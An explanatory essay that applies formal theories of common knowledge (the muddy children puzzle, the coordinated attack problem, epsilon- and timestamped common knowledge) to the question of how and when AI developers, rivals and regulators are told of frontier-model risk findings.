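# Common knowledge and the disclosure of AI risk findings: must developers and regulators be told at the same time?

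## Who has to learn of a risk finding, and what it means for everyone to know

Companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, test them for dangers before and after release. Suppose one of these tests reveals a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards and makes it help plan a biological attack. Rival companies train their models in much the same way, so the prompt may well work on those too. The company can repair its own model without telling anyone, but to get the other models repaired, it has to choose whom to tell and in what order. The rivals could repair their models, and a regulator could require them to. A public warning would reach both the rivals and the regulator, but also anyone who wants to use the prompt.

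The order of disclosure matters both for speed and because some responses depend on what each party thinks the others have heard. A developer that withdraws a popular model while its rivals keep selling theirs loses customers and removes only part of the danger. Before withdrawing the model, the developer may want to be sure that its rivals know about the finding and are not holding back because they doubt that the developer knows too.

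Philosophers, economists and computer scientists call a fact common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), David Hume argued in 1740 that people cannot coordinate unless each knows what to expect of the others, and David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in 1969. The central work in computer science, *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990), proves that a group can come to common knowledge only if all its members come to it at the same moment. Whether this is a reason to tell developers and regulators of a risk finding at the same time depends on what they have to do with the finding and how much they have to know about each other to do it.

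### The parties and the kinds of finding

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an American early-warning system, sorts the parties by role. Finders discover the danger, a coordinator (or clearinghouse) receives reports and passes them to those who need them, and defenders can act on the danger. One organisation can fill several roles. The developer is often the finder, because it tests its own models, and usually also a defender, because it can restrict or withdraw them.

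Rival developers are defenders whose own models may have the same problem. The proposal lists checking peer companies' models among the necessary steps after a report, and suggests that governments could order tests of other models trained on a similar scale. Regulators have legal powers over developers. Government testing institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, evaluate models and can find risks themselves or check other people's findings. Outside evaluators do similar work under contract or on their own initiative. The people who could be harmed range from ordinary users to the operators of a power grid. Some of them could protect themselves if they knew, but a warning broad enough to reach them all will also reach attackers.

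Who hears of a danger first depends partly on who finds it. When Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, discovers a new security vulnerability, it generally tells the affected developer before the public. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, it may also tell other developers if it has reason to believe their systems share the flaw. A rival could learn of a shared flaw from the evaluator rather than from the company whose model first showed it. Whether the rival also learns who else was notified depends on how the evaluator words the notice.

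A risk finding is evidence that a frontier model has a dangerous capability, that its safeguards have a flaw, or that the model has caused or nearly caused harm. Each kind of finding tends to reach people through a different channel.

The ability to break into the computer systems that run critical infrastructure would be a dangerous capability. A finding that one model has it also concerns rival developers, since their next models may have it even if their current ones don't. The prompt in the opening example exposes a flaw in safeguards. An early private warning helps more with some flaws than with others. Transluce gives developers advance notice mainly of vulnerabilities that could soon cause harm and that have a specific fix. For behavioural problems such as flattery or deception, which may have no ready fix, it decides case by case.

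An incident is something that has happened or almost happened. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates incident reporting from other information sharing. The Forum is an industry body whose member firms are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under its scheme, companies share information about flaws, capabilities and outside threats continuously and in several directions, while an incident report typically goes one way, from a company to an authority, after an event that meets a set definition. Near misses don't fit neatly into either category, and the Forum would leave most of them to voluntary sharing.

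That division could leave a gap when the cause of an incident at one company is also present at others. For example, Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the testing company Irregular told four developers in late July 2026 of breaches it later described as a single issue, and that the four disclosed them separately over seven weeks.

Saying that a company or an agency "knows" something is shorthand for saying that the people in it who can act on the fact know it. This shorthand leaves out how news travels within an organisation, where it can stop before it reaches another one. When OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents in September 2026, it was also rolling out a new process for reporting safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

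### A ladder of knowledge

Halpern and Moses distinguish several senses, from weak to strong, in which a group of such parties can know something. They need only two assumptions about knowledge. The first is that what a party knows at a given time depends only on its own history, meaning what it started with and what it has observed since. The second is that a party can know only what is true, so a false belief doesn't count as knowledge. Here φ stands for the fact in question, and Kᵢφ means "party i knows φ".

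| State of the group | Symbol | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed knowledge | Dφ | Someone who knew everything that each member knows would know φ |
| Someone knows | Sφ | Kᵢφ is true for at least one member i |
| Everyone knows (mutual knowledge, level one) | Eφ | Kᵢφ is true for every member i |
| Everyone knows that everyone knows (level two) | E²φ | E(Eφ) is true |
| Common knowledge | Cφ | Eφ, E²φ, E³φ and so on are all true, without end |

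Each state implies the ones above it in the table but can hold without the ones below it. Suppose the group consists of the developer from the opening example, one rival and a regulator, and let φ be the fact that the prompt works on both the developer's model and the rival's.

At the start, the developer has worked out that the prompt exploits a weakness in a widely used safety-training dataset and therefore works on any model trained on that dataset. The rival used the dataset but has never seen the prompt. Neither knows φ, but a person with access to both companies' files could deduce it, so the group has only distributed knowledge of φ.

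The developer then tries the prompt on the rival's public service, and it works. Now someone knows.

Next the developer writes to the rival and, in a separate confidential letter, to the regulator. Both check the finding and confirm it to the developer. All three now know φ, so it is mutual knowledge. But neither letter mentioned the other, so the rival doesn't know whether the regulator has been told, and it may plan its repairs assuming that no official is monitoring them.

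To reach level two, the developer must send a second pair of letters telling each recipient that the other has received and confirmed the finding. If the developer is reliable, each of the three then knows that all three know of the finding. They still do not reach level three, because the rival cannot tell whether the regulator got a second letter, and so does not know whether the regulator knows that the rival knows. More letters would settle that doubt, but a similar one would arise at the next level.

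The developer can create common knowledge by inviting the other two to a meeting and reading the finding aloud. Everyone hears it, everyone sees the others hear it, and everyone sees that too. If we ignore tiny differences in when each person takes in the words, no one has reason to doubt that the others know, that the others know everyone knows, and so on.

These distinctions would vanish if all parties worked from one shared memory. Halpern and Moses give the example of processors whose knowledge rests entirely on a memory that all of them can read, so whatever any of them knows is at once common knowledge. Companies and agencies are more like processors that have separate memories and exchange messages, and in that setting each level of knowledge is distinct. Different kinds of communication also help at different levels. Halpern and Moses call it fact discovery when a group turns distributed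 knowledge into knowledge that some or all members hold, and fact publication when a fact becomes common knowledge. A clearinghouse that matched the developer's report with the rival's training records would be doing fact discovery, but even if it did this well, the recipients could still not know who else had been informed.

"Publication" here need not mean telling the public, because all these states of knowledge are relative to a group. Three parties in a closed room can have common knowledge of something that nobody outside has heard. This matters for dangerous findings. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* aims to give defenders as much time as possible by limiting awareness of a capability to those who need it. Simultaneous disclosure to a short list of recipients is compatible with that aim, but disclosing to the whole world at once may not be.

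### The muddy children puzzle

A meeting can add something even after every participant has received a letter. Halpern and Moses introduce their subject with a well-known puzzle that shows how.

Two children, Alice and Bob, both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father tells them both together, "At least one of you has mud on your forehead." He then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The children are truthful, reason perfectly and answer at the same time. Both answer no the first time he asks and yes the second time.

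Alice works out that she is muddy because Bob answered no to the first question. If she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud, concluded from his father's statement that he himself was muddy, and answered yes. Bob reasons the same way about Alice.

Each child already knew what the father told them, since each could see a muddy forehead. Yet if he had asked his questions without first making the statement, the children would have answered no forever. Bob would have said no to the first question whether Alice was muddy or clean, so Alice would have learned nothing from his answer.

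Listing the possibilities shows what changed: both children are muddy, only Bob is, only Alice is, or neither is. In fact both are. Alice sees that Bob is muddy but cannot rule out that only he is. If only he were, Bob would see a clean Alice and could not rule out that neither of them was muddy. So at least one child is muddy in every case that is one such step of doubt away from the truth, but not in every case two steps away. Halpern and Moses show that, in general, Eᵏφ holds exactly when φ is true in every case reachable in k such steps, and Cφ holds when φ is true in every case reachable in any number of steps. Before the father speaks, then, the children have E but not E². His statement rules out the case of no mud for both children together, and after that no chain of doubts, however long, can lead back to it.

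Suppose the father instead takes each child aside and says the same words in private, without the other noticing. Alice already knows what he tells her, because she can see the mud on Bob. As far as she knows, she could be clean, in which case Bob sees no mud, and he may not have been told of any. She would therefore expect Bob to say no whether she is muddy or clean, so she learns nothing from his answer. Repeating the question does not change this, and Halpern and Moses conclude that telling the children privately would not have helped at all.

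Logicians have since built formal models of both kinds of telling. In the models described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016), a public announcement rules out possibilities for every listener at once, while a completely private one informs its recipient and leaves everyone else believing that nothing has happened. *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), from the same encyclopedia, gives an example in which Betty can email Fred and then send the same words to Barney, or address one email to both. Both men learn that she is coming to town either way, but only the joint email lets each count on the other knowing. The developer's first two letters were like Betty's separate emails.

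Private telling can still work, though, because the children do not need common knowledge. With two muddy foreheads, level two is enough, and in general k muddy children need level k. Suppose the father whispers to each child, "At least one of you is muddy, and I have told the other one so." Alice now knows that Bob has heard. If she were clean, he would say yes to the first question, so when he says no, she knows she is muddy. The two private conversations can replace the public announcement even if they happen at different times, as long as both happen before the questions begin. The plain whispers failed because they left out who else had been told.

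### Three questions in one

Must developers and regulators be told at the same time? The puzzle suggests that this is really three questions, which can have different answers.

There is reason to think that common knowledge requires simultaneity. If a fact is common knowledge, everyone in the group knows that it is, so no member can reach that state before the others. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *Common knowledge revisited*, use this to link common knowledge to events that happen to all parties together. The parties can still first hear of the fact at different times, as long as it becomes common knowledge for all of them at once. Alice and Bob might have noticed each other's mud an hour apart, and the announcement would have had the same effect. A developer could warn a regulator on Monday and a rival on Wednesday, then make the finding common knowledge by bringing them together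 on Friday.

Not every good response to a risk finding requires common knowledge. To repair its own model, a company needs to know only that the flaw exists. The muddy children need a finite number of levels of knowledge about what the others know. In the coordinated attack problem, two generals must attack together or not at all, and can communicate only by messengers who may be lost. Halpern and Moses proved that no finite number of levels is enough in that case. It is not obvious how much shared knowledge a joint withdrawal of AI models requires. That depends on what a company loses if it acts and the others do not, and on how sure it has to be before it will take that chance.

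Taken strictly, real channels meet the theorem's assumptions. Even people in one room take in a sentence at slightly different moments, and on a fine enough time scale this prevents common knowledge from ever arising. Yet people do make and keep agreements. Fagin and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest resolving it either by measuring time more coarsely, so that small differences disappear, or by requiring less than perfect coordination. Companies and regulators act over hours and days, so differences of a few milliseconds should not matter to them. The delay is harder to dismiss when a notice sits unread over a weekend or waits a week for a lawyer's approval.

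## Why common knowledge requires everyone to learn at the same moment

For a while, a sender cannot tell whether a notice will arrive late or not at all. Computer scientists use the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray formalised in 1978, to study how this uncertainty affects joint action. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, describe it as the first problem in distributed computing (computing by separate machines that exchange messages) to be proved unsolvable. Halpern and Moses later used the concept of knowledge to explain why it cannot be solved, and their explanation applies well beyond the problem's military setting.

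### Two generals and a messenger

Two divisions of an army are camped on hills above a valley where the enemy is waiting. If both attack at the same time they will win, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals start without a plan, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who needs an hour for each trip and may get lost or be captured. Suppose he happens to get through every time. How many trips must he make before the generals can attack?

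No number of messages is enough for two generals to be sure of attacking together if any message might be lost. Suppose General A proposes an attack at dawn, and the messenger delivers the proposal to General B. A does not know that it arrived, and B will stay in camp if it did not, so A will not attack yet. B understands this and sends back an acknowledgement, which also arrives. But B cannot tell whether it arrived, and A will attack only if it did. A can acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A does not know whether that message arrived, and however many messages they exchange, the sender of the last one has the same doubt.

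Halpern and Moses prove by induction on the number of messages delivered before the attack that a cleverer scheme would fail too. If none is delivered, B never hears of the plan and there is no joint attack. Suppose that k messages are not enough, but that some scheme works with k + 1. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would also attack if it were lost. Under a working scheme, neither general ever attacks alone, so the other must then attack too, even without the last message. The scheme would therefore succeed with k messages, which contradicts the assumption.

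The messenger in the story never fails. What defeats the generals is that he might have.

Two rival developers would be in the same position if each would withdraw a model only when certain that the other was withdrawing at the same moment, and if they could communicate only by emails that might go unread. Halpern and Moses point out that each delivered message can add at most one level of knowledge about the plan. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove an exact version of this for parties who write to one another in rounds. They give each party a score that rises only when it hears that all the others have caught up, and show that the score equals the depth of the party's knowledge about what the others know. If the parties may act on coin tosses, they can make a split decision unlikely, but no scheme over R rounds can bring its worst-case probability below 1 in R.

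### Knowledge as truth in every situation a party cannot exclude

Yemini and Cohen, who proved the generals' problem unsolvable in 1979, remarked that such proofs were cumbersome without formal tools. Halpern and Moses supply one such tool, a definition of knowledge.

A run is one complete course of events, and a point is a moment within a run. A party's local history at a point consists of what it started with, the messages it has sent and received so far and, if it has a clock, its readings so far. Two points are indistinguishable to a party if it has the same local history at both. Party i knows φ at a point exactly when φ is true at every point that i cannot distinguish from it.

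Suppose a developer emailed a risk finding to a regulator on Monday and has heard nothing since. In one run an official has read the email, and in another a spam filter has caught it. The developer has the same history in both runs, so it does not know that the regulator knows of the finding, even if the official has read the email.

Under this definition, a party knows everything that follows from its history, whether or not anyone has worked it out. This is useful for proofs of impossibility, because if perfect reasoners cannot do something with the information they have, a real company with the same information cannot do it either.

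The chains of doubt from the muddy children puzzle also apply here, with points in place of cases. φ is not common knowledge if there is a chain of points that ends where φ is false, and at least one member of the group cannot tell apart each pair of neighboring points, though it need not be the same member for every pair.

Halpern and Moses use the induction rule to show that something is common knowledge. In its simplest form, the rule says that if everyone knows φ whenever φ is true, then φ is common knowledge whenever it is true. If φ is true, everyone knows φ. Everyone also knows that everyone knows φ whenever it is true, so everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and the same step repeats without end.

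### A joint attack that cannot fail

Halpern and Moses show in Proposition 4 that, under any scheme in which neither general ever attacks alone, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge between them that they are attacking.

The proof assumes that each general follows a fixed rule, so his history and clock determine what he does. Let ψ be the fact that both generals are attacking. If ψ is true at some point, then at any other point that A cannot distinguish from it, A has the same history, so his rule makes him attack there too. Since the scheme is correct, B also attacks. So ψ is true at every point that A cannot exclude, which means that A knows ψ. The same reasoning applies to B. Everyone therefore knows ψ whenever it is true, and by the induction rule it is common knowledge.

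The same argument applies outside battle, to any action that several parties are certain to take at the same instant or not at all. If three developers followed a rule that each withdraws its model only at the exact moment the others do, the withdrawal would be common knowledge among them when it happened. The conclusion does not follow if one company can safely act an hour or a week before the next. Halpern and Moses suspect that real generals could manage with less than perfect simultaneity.

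### Why every history has to change at once

The link between common knowledge and simultaneity comes from two short lemmas. By Lemma 2, the following three statements are equivalent for any group:

- φ is common knowledge in the group.
- Every member knows φ and knows that φ is common knowledge.
- At least one member knows φ and knows that φ is common knowledge.

If φ is common knowledge, then every party knows that it is, so at least one party does. Conversely, if even one party knows that φ is common knowledge, then it is, assuming only that a party cannot know something false. So no party can reach common knowledge before the others.

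Lemma 3 follows directly and states that if some member of the group has the same history at two points, then φ is common knowledge at both or at neither.

Suppose time is measured in days, and a finding was not common knowledge on Monday but is on Tuesday. If the regulator's history had stayed the same between the two days, then by Lemma 3 the finding would be common knowledge on both or on neither. So the regulator's history must have changed, and by the same argument so must every other party's. Each party must have received or observed something in that interval, though not necessarily the same kind of thing. One might open a letter while another hears a voice on the phone or sees its clock reach noon.

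Fagin and colleagues show that if each party can be in only finitely many different states, as is true of any real system, common knowledge amounts to some finite level of knowledge, though perhaps a very high one. The obstacle is therefore not that the definition seems to require each party to learn infinitely many facts. Common knowledge remains just as unattainable under the conditions that defeat the generals, because the parties still cannot change state at the same moment.

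### Notices that may be lost or delayed without limit

Theorem 5 extends the generals' failure to every fact and every exchange of messages over an unreliable channel. Halpern and Moses call communication "not guaranteed" when two conditions hold. First, at any moment, it is possible that no more messages will ever arrive. Second, a party who receives no messages for some period must consider it possible that nobody else received any either.

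Any run can be compared with a silent run that starts in the same way and has the same clock readings, but in which no message arrives before time t. According to the theorem, φ is common knowledge at time t in the first run exactly when it is common knowledge at time t in the silent one, so the messages make no difference to whether φ is common knowledge at that time.

The proof is again by induction on the number of messages received. If none has arrived by time t, each party has the same history in both runs, and the result follows from Lemma 3. Now suppose the theorem holds for runs with up to k messages, and consider a run with k + 1 in which the regulator received the last one. The developer has received nothing since, so it cannot rule out an alternative run in which that message never arrived. The developer's history is the same in the alternative run as in the actual one, so by Lemma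 3 common knowledge is either present in both or absent from both. The alternative run has at most k messages, so the theorem holds for it and therefore also for the run with k + 1.

The generals' failure follows from these results. They have no initial plan, so they do not attack in the silent run, and their attack is not common knowledge there. By Theorem 5, it is not common knowledge in any other run that starts the same way. By Proposition 4, they cannot attack without this common knowledge, so under any correct scheme neither general ever attacks.

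Some facts can still become common knowledge without any messages. If everyone can see the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. Developers might therefore try agreeing on a date in advance. Suppose two developers have arranged to withdraw their models at noon on 1 June unless they call it off by email, and again that neither may ever withdraw alone. If no email gets through, both withdraw, and their withdrawal is common knowledge. But Theorem 5 also implies that the withdrawal is then common knowledge at noon in every run that starts the same way, whatever emails they have exchanged, so they can never call it off. They can carry out a fixed plan together, but they cannot use an unreliable channel to make the plan depend on news.

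Theorem 7 covers a channel that delivers every message but may take any length of time to do so. At any given moment, a sender cannot tell a delayed message from a lost one. The proof of Theorem 5 used only the condition about parties who receive nothing, which still holds here, so the same conclusion follows. An agency that eventually reads every notice but has no deadline is therefore no better for creating common knowledge than one that loses some of them.

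### A notice without a date

A deadline alone does not create common knowledge. Halpern and Moses show this with two processors, R2 and D2, which can stand for a developer and a regulator.

Suppose a developer sends a regulator a notice of a risk finding at noon on Monday, and the regulator reads it at noon on Tuesday. It is common knowledge between them that the regulator reads every notice either immediately or exactly one day later. The notice has no date, and the two have no other contact.

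By Tuesday noon the full day has passed, so the developer knows that the regulator knows of the notice. But for all the regulator knows, the developer sent it only a moment ago and would have to wait until Wednesday to be sure that anyone had read it. So on Tuesday the regulator does not know that the developer knows that the regulator knows.

On Wednesday the regulator knows the developer is sure that the notice was read, since the developer must be sure by then even if it sent the notice as late as Tuesday. The developer can follow this reasoning too. It does not know whether the regulator read the notice on Monday or Tuesday, but in either case the regulator will have reached this conclusion by Wednesday.

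| Time | How often "the developer knows that the regulator knows" can truthfully be repeated |
|---|---|
| Monday noon | Not at all |
| Tuesday noon | Once |
| Wednesday noon | Twice |
| Thursday noon | Three times |
| k days after sending | k times |

Each repetition costs one more day. Common knowledge would require every number of repetitions, so it never comes.

A regulator who reads the notice on Tuesday cannot rule out that the developer sent it that day. A developer who sent it on Tuesday could not rule out that the regulator would read it on Wednesday. A regulator who read it on Wednesday could not rule out that it was sent on Wednesday, so each pair of doubts moves the possible sending date one day later. On any date, a long enough chain of these doubts leads to a case in which the developer has not yet sent the notice.

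Uncertainty about the delay prevents common knowledge, however short the delay is. In Fagin and colleagues' version of the example, the delay is at most one nanosecond, and the parties still never reach common knowledge. But if it were common knowledge that every notice takes exactly one day, the regulator could work out when the developer had sent this one, and the notice would be common knowledge at noon on Tuesday.

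### The same notice with a date

If the developer writes "Sent at noon on Monday" at the top of the notice, the notice becomes common knowledge at noon on Tuesday, because the regulator still reads every notice within a day and both parties can see the same clock.

Let φ be the fact that the developer sent the dated notice at noon on Monday and that it is now noon on Tuesday or later. Whenever φ is true, the developer knows it, because it remembers sending the notice and can see the clock. The regulator also knows it, because by then it has read the dated notice and can see the clock. Since both know φ whenever it is true, the induction rule implies that φ is common knowledge whenever it is true.

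The date shows the regulator that the developer did not send the notice on Tuesday, which removes the first doubt in the chain and the later doubts that depend on it. The developer still cannot tell whether the regulator read the notice on Monday or Tuesday, but this is harmless because the regulator will have read it by noon on Tuesday either way.

This agrees with Lemma 2, even though the developer may have known of the finding for weeks and the regulator may have read the notice a day before the deadline. Both histories change at noon on Tuesday because the clock reading in each one changes.

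Notices sent and read at different times can therefore create common knowledge, even without a meeting. Suppose the developer writes to a regulator at noon on Monday and to a rival at noon on Wednesday. Both notices give this schedule and name both recipients. If it is common knowledge that the developer keeps to its schedules and that each recipient reads its mail within a day, then the finding is common knowledge among all three at noon on Thursday. The rival has lost two days in which it could have been repairing its model. That may be a serious objection to the schedule, but it concerns speed, which the theorem does not address.

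Sending notices at the same time is also not enough to create common knowledge. Two undated notices that do not mention each other create only mutual knowledge, even if both recipients read them in the same second.

The dated notice creates common knowledge only if it is already common knowledge that everyone will read it in time. If recipients usually read their mail within a day, the developer cannot be sure on Tuesday that the regulator has read the notice. Theorem 5 then applies again, even when all clocks agree perfectly.

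### Small errors in timing

The dated notice also relied on a perfectly shared clock. Theorem 8 shows that without one, in a system with what Halpern and Moses call temporal imprecision, a fact that was not common knowledge at the start can never become common knowledge.

With temporal imprecision, one party could always be running slightly behind the others without anyone being able to detect it. Suppose the regulator had started work one second later, its clock had been one second behind, messages to it had taken one second longer, and messages from it had taken one second less. The other parties would still have sent and received everything at the same times, and the regulator's clock would have shown the same time at each event, so nobody would have noticed the difference. Halpern and Moses prove that such a shift, even if only a tiny one, is always possible when there is some uncertainty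 about when each party starts and how long each message takes.

The proof of the theorem uses such shifts to build a chain of moments, each of which some party cannot distinguish from the next. The other parties cannot distinguish the present moment in the actual run from the same moment in the shifted run. The regulator cannot distinguish that moment in the shifted run from a slightly earlier moment in the actual run. Repeating these two steps leads back to the beginning, and by Lemma 3 nothing that was not common knowledge then can be common knowledge now.

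Two parties can exchange many messages and still not reach common knowledge. In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2023) consider two parties without a common clock whose messages each take one or two seconds. If every reply comes back after three seconds, the parties cannot tell which leg takes one second and which takes two. That doubt keeps everything they write from becoming common knowledge. By the same reasoning, nothing said in a video meeting is common knowledge when the meeting ends, because the internet delay fluctuates. Gonczarowski and Moses regard these results as a fault in the traditional definition and propose one that does not require simultaneity.

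### What telephones, meetings and publication change

The two lemmas assume only that a party's knowledge depends on its own history and that it cannot know anything false, so they hold however much communications improve. Theorems 5, 7 and 8 depend on conditions about channels and clocks, which institutions can often change.

A telephone call removes the generals' main difficulty because each party hears the other respond, and both soon notice if the line goes dead. Fagin and colleagues list telephone conversations among the standard ways of reaching agreement, along with handshakes, conversations in person and the joint signing of a contract. Each of these happens to every participant at the same time. Fagin and colleagues prove that when events at different parties always occur together, their occurrence is common knowledge. The call has to include everyone, though, because separate calls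 that do not mention each other would do no more than the father's plain whispers to each child.

On a fine enough time scale, a telephone call is also a series of messages with uncertain delays, so Theorem 8 applies to it. Fagin and colleagues offer a test under which one may ignore these small delays if the parties' plan still achieves its stated goal with the delays included. In their example, each muddy child needs between 8 and 10 milliseconds to take in what the father says. The children still answer every question correctly, so one can treat them as hearing him together, unless they must also answer at exactly the same instant. A plan for all developers to withdraw a model by the end of Friday would easily pass this test, but a plan that forbids any company to withdraw even a second before the others would fail it.

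Meetings create common knowledge in the same way as calls, but people can also have it through membership of a community. Licensed drivers, for example, have common knowledge of what a red light means. Halpern and Moses take this idea from the psychologists Clark and Marshall. A disclosure scheme could use both sources. Its members could meet to adopt a rule that everyone reads each notice within a day. The rule has to be common knowledge before the first notice goes out, and adopting it together could make it so. After that, dated notices would be enough, provided everyone kept to the rule.

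Another, riskier way to avoid the limits set by the theorems is to act before common knowledge exists. The developer in the undated example could treat the notice as common knowledge as soon as it sends it. Halpern and Moses observe that this belief would be false for at most a day, until the regulator had read the notice and come to believe the same. They compare it to a database with copies at several sites, which record a new transaction at slightly different times and disagree in the meantime. The error may never matter if nobody has to act during that day, but if the developer announces on Monday afternoon that it and the regulator are handling the problem together, reporters may call an official who has never heard of the problem.

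Posting a finding on a website differs from announcing it at a meeting because the company does not know who has read it. Readers arrive at different times, and nothing limits how long they may take. Without further arrangements, a web page is therefore a message with unbounded delay, and Theorem 7 applies to it. The page would work like the dated notice if every developer and regulator in a scheme had to check it by noon each day and always did. Press coverage can make it very unlikely that a large developer has missed a serious finding. That falls short of the certainty the theorems concern, but it may be enough for a company to act on.

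## Weaker forms of common knowledge that real channels can reach

Companies sign joint statements and banks settle payments every day over channels whose exact delays nobody knows. By Theorem 8, they never gain new common knowledge by doing so. Halpern and Moses consider whether this is a paradox, but they keep their definition of common knowledge and conclude that few joint actions require it. If the parties may act within a day of each other, or at any time before a deadline, a weaker state of knowledge is enough, and channels with uncertain delays can often produce one.

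### A state that refers to itself

Alice and Bob do not work through the levels of knowledge one by one when their father speaks. As Halpern and Moses describe it, the children enter a single state in which each of them knows two things: that at least one forehead is muddy, and that they are in this state. If X is the state and φ the fact, then

X = E(φ and X).

The group is in state X exactly when everyone knows both φ and that the group is in state X. Repeatedly replacing the final "the group is in state X" with the full condition gives back the endless list of levels.

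The equation has several solutions. One is a statement that is never true. Nobody can know a falsehood, so both sides of the equation are then false. Another is common knowledge of φ together with some further fact, such as the date. The weakest solution is common knowledge of φ alone, which holds whenever any other solution does. Logicians call it the greatest fixed point because it is true in the largest set of situations.

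To define weaker states, Halpern and Moses keep the equation and replace E, "everyone knows".

| State | Symbol | What replaces "everyone knows φ" |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-common knowledge | Cᵋφ | Each party knows φ at some moment within a window of length ε that includes the present |
| Eventual common knowledge | C◇φ | Each party knows φ at some moment, past, present or future |
| Timestamped common knowledge | Cᵀφ | Each party knows φ when its own clock reads T |

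Common knowledge implies epsilon-common knowledge for every window, and epsilon-common knowledge for any window implies eventual common knowledge.

### A bulletin that everyone reads within 48 hours

Suppose a clearinghouse sends a bulletin about a risk finding to all the developers and regulators in a scheme, and the recipients always read a bulletin within 48 hours of one another. The first to read it knows that the others will read it within 48 hours, and that each of them will then know that all the recipients read it within 48 hours of one another. So if anyone has read the bulletin, there is a 48-hour window in which every recipient learns that someone has read it. The induction rule also holds for this kind of knowledge, so the bulletin is 48-hour common knowledge as soon as one recipient has read it.

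This supports any plan in which the parties must act within 48 hours of one another, since each can act on reading the bulletin. In Fagin and colleagues' version with the generals, every message arrives within ε, so General A sends the order and attacks immediately, and General B attacks when the order arrives. Developers could install a new filter in the same way, but for up to two days an attacker blocked by one company's model could still try another's.

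The sender can sometimes shorten the gap between the two parties' actions by waiting. In the example of the undated notice, the regulator reads it either immediately or exactly one day later. If the developer acts when it sends the notice and the regulator acts on reading it, they may act a full day apart. If the developer waits half a day, the regulator acts half a day before or after it. Halpern and Moses remark that the two parties have half-day common knowledge by then.

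With epsilon-common knowledge, unlike ordinary common knowledge, the fact may no longer be true. Each party has to know φ only at some moment in the window, and φ may change during that window. Everyone may even know φ at one moment in the window and its opposite at another. This cannot happen with what Halpern and Moses call stable facts, which remain true once they are true. A bulletin should therefore say "On 3 June the prompt worked on all three models" and not "The prompt works on all three models", which may be false by the time the last recipient reads it.

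### A registry that everyone will consult some day

Suppose instead that the clearinghouse posts findings in a registry that every developer is sure to check eventually, but not by any particular date. A developer that reads an entry knows that all the others have read it or will read it, so the entry is eventual common knowledge.

This is enough for a promise such as "if one of us adds this prompt to its safety tests, all of us eventually will", but not for a promise with a time limit. By Theorem 11, a channel with no limit on delivery time cannot create epsilon-common knowledge, however long the window. If developers want to promise that each will repair its model within 90 days of the first repair, they need a rule about how often members check the registry, and more detailed entries cannot replace that rule.

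### A notice that takes effect at a stated hour

The dated notice in the previous section created common knowledge because both parties could see the same clock. With timestamped common knowledge, each party can use its own clock.

In Halpern and Moses's example, the sender knows that the two clocks differ by at most δ and that messages take at most ε to arrive. The sender states in the message when it was sent and that it will arrive within ε + δ of that time on both clocks. If notices take up to a day and clocks may be five minutes apart, a developer that sends a notice at noon on Monday would make it effective at 12:05 on Tuesday. When either party's clock shows 12:05 on Tuesday, that party knows of the notice and knows that the other party will know of it when the other party's clock shows the same time.

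How close this comes to ordinary common knowledge depends on the clocks. By Theorem 12, if the clocks always agree, the parties have ordinary common knowledge at the stated hour. If the clocks are always within ε of each other, they have epsilon-common knowledge. If the only guarantee is that every clock will show the stated hour at some point, they have only eventual common knowledge. A notice effective at "9 a.m. local time" in London and San Francisco creates epsilon-common knowledge with ε equal to eight hours. Making it effective at 5 p.m. Greenwich time instead reduces ε to the discrepancy between the offices' clocks.

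The "clock" can also be a count of stages. Computer protocols often run in numbered phases that machines finish at slightly different times, and Halpern and Moses treat the phase number as a clock reading. Members of a disclosure scheme could agree that a notice takes effect for each member when that member enters stage two of its response. But if one member might never reach stage two, the notice may not even become eventual common knowledge.

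A staged plan may set a different interval for each party. A rival might have to act within two days of the regulator, and publication might have to wait at least a week after that. Gonczarowski and Moses analyse tasks with such time limits in *Timely Common Knowledge* (2013). They use a set of linked equations to define a separate state of knowledge for each party, then use these states to determine which tasks the parties can carry out and what the best solutions are.

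### When notices can get lost

The bulletin, the registry and the effective hour all depend on a channel that delivers every message. Suppose instead that messengers can get lost, but the generals no longer have to attack together. A correct scheme need only ensure that if one attacks, the other eventually will. Halpern and Moses show in Proposition 10 that neither general ever attacks under such a scheme.

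In the proof, a general who attacks knows that at least one general has attacked. Because the scheme is correct, he also knows that the other will eventually attack and will then know this too. By the induction rule, the fact that at least one has attacked is then eventual common knowledge. But if no messenger ever gets through, neither attacks, so this eventual common knowledge never arises. By Theorem 9, a fact that never becomes eventual common knowledge when no message arrives never does so when messages do arrive either. The same holds for epsilon-common knowledge.

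This result also explains why Halpern and Moses start from the equation rather than the list of levels. Suppose every messenger happens to arrive and the generals keep acknowledging each other's messages forever. They eventually reach every level of knowledge about General A's wish to attack, so every item on the list is true. But by Theorem 9, his wish never becomes eventual common knowledge, and they still cannot safely act on it.

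Two developers therefore cannot guarantee that if one withdraws its model the other will eventually follow, if their emails might go unread and both would keep selling when no email arrived. The conclusion changes if they are willing to act on silence. Halpern and Moses describe two processors with synchronised clocks that send each other "OK" at regular intervals. Each stops sending as soon as an expected "OK" fails to arrive. If one message is lost, its recipient notices and stops sending, so the other processor notices one interval later. The failure becomes epsilon-common knowledge because messages did not get through.

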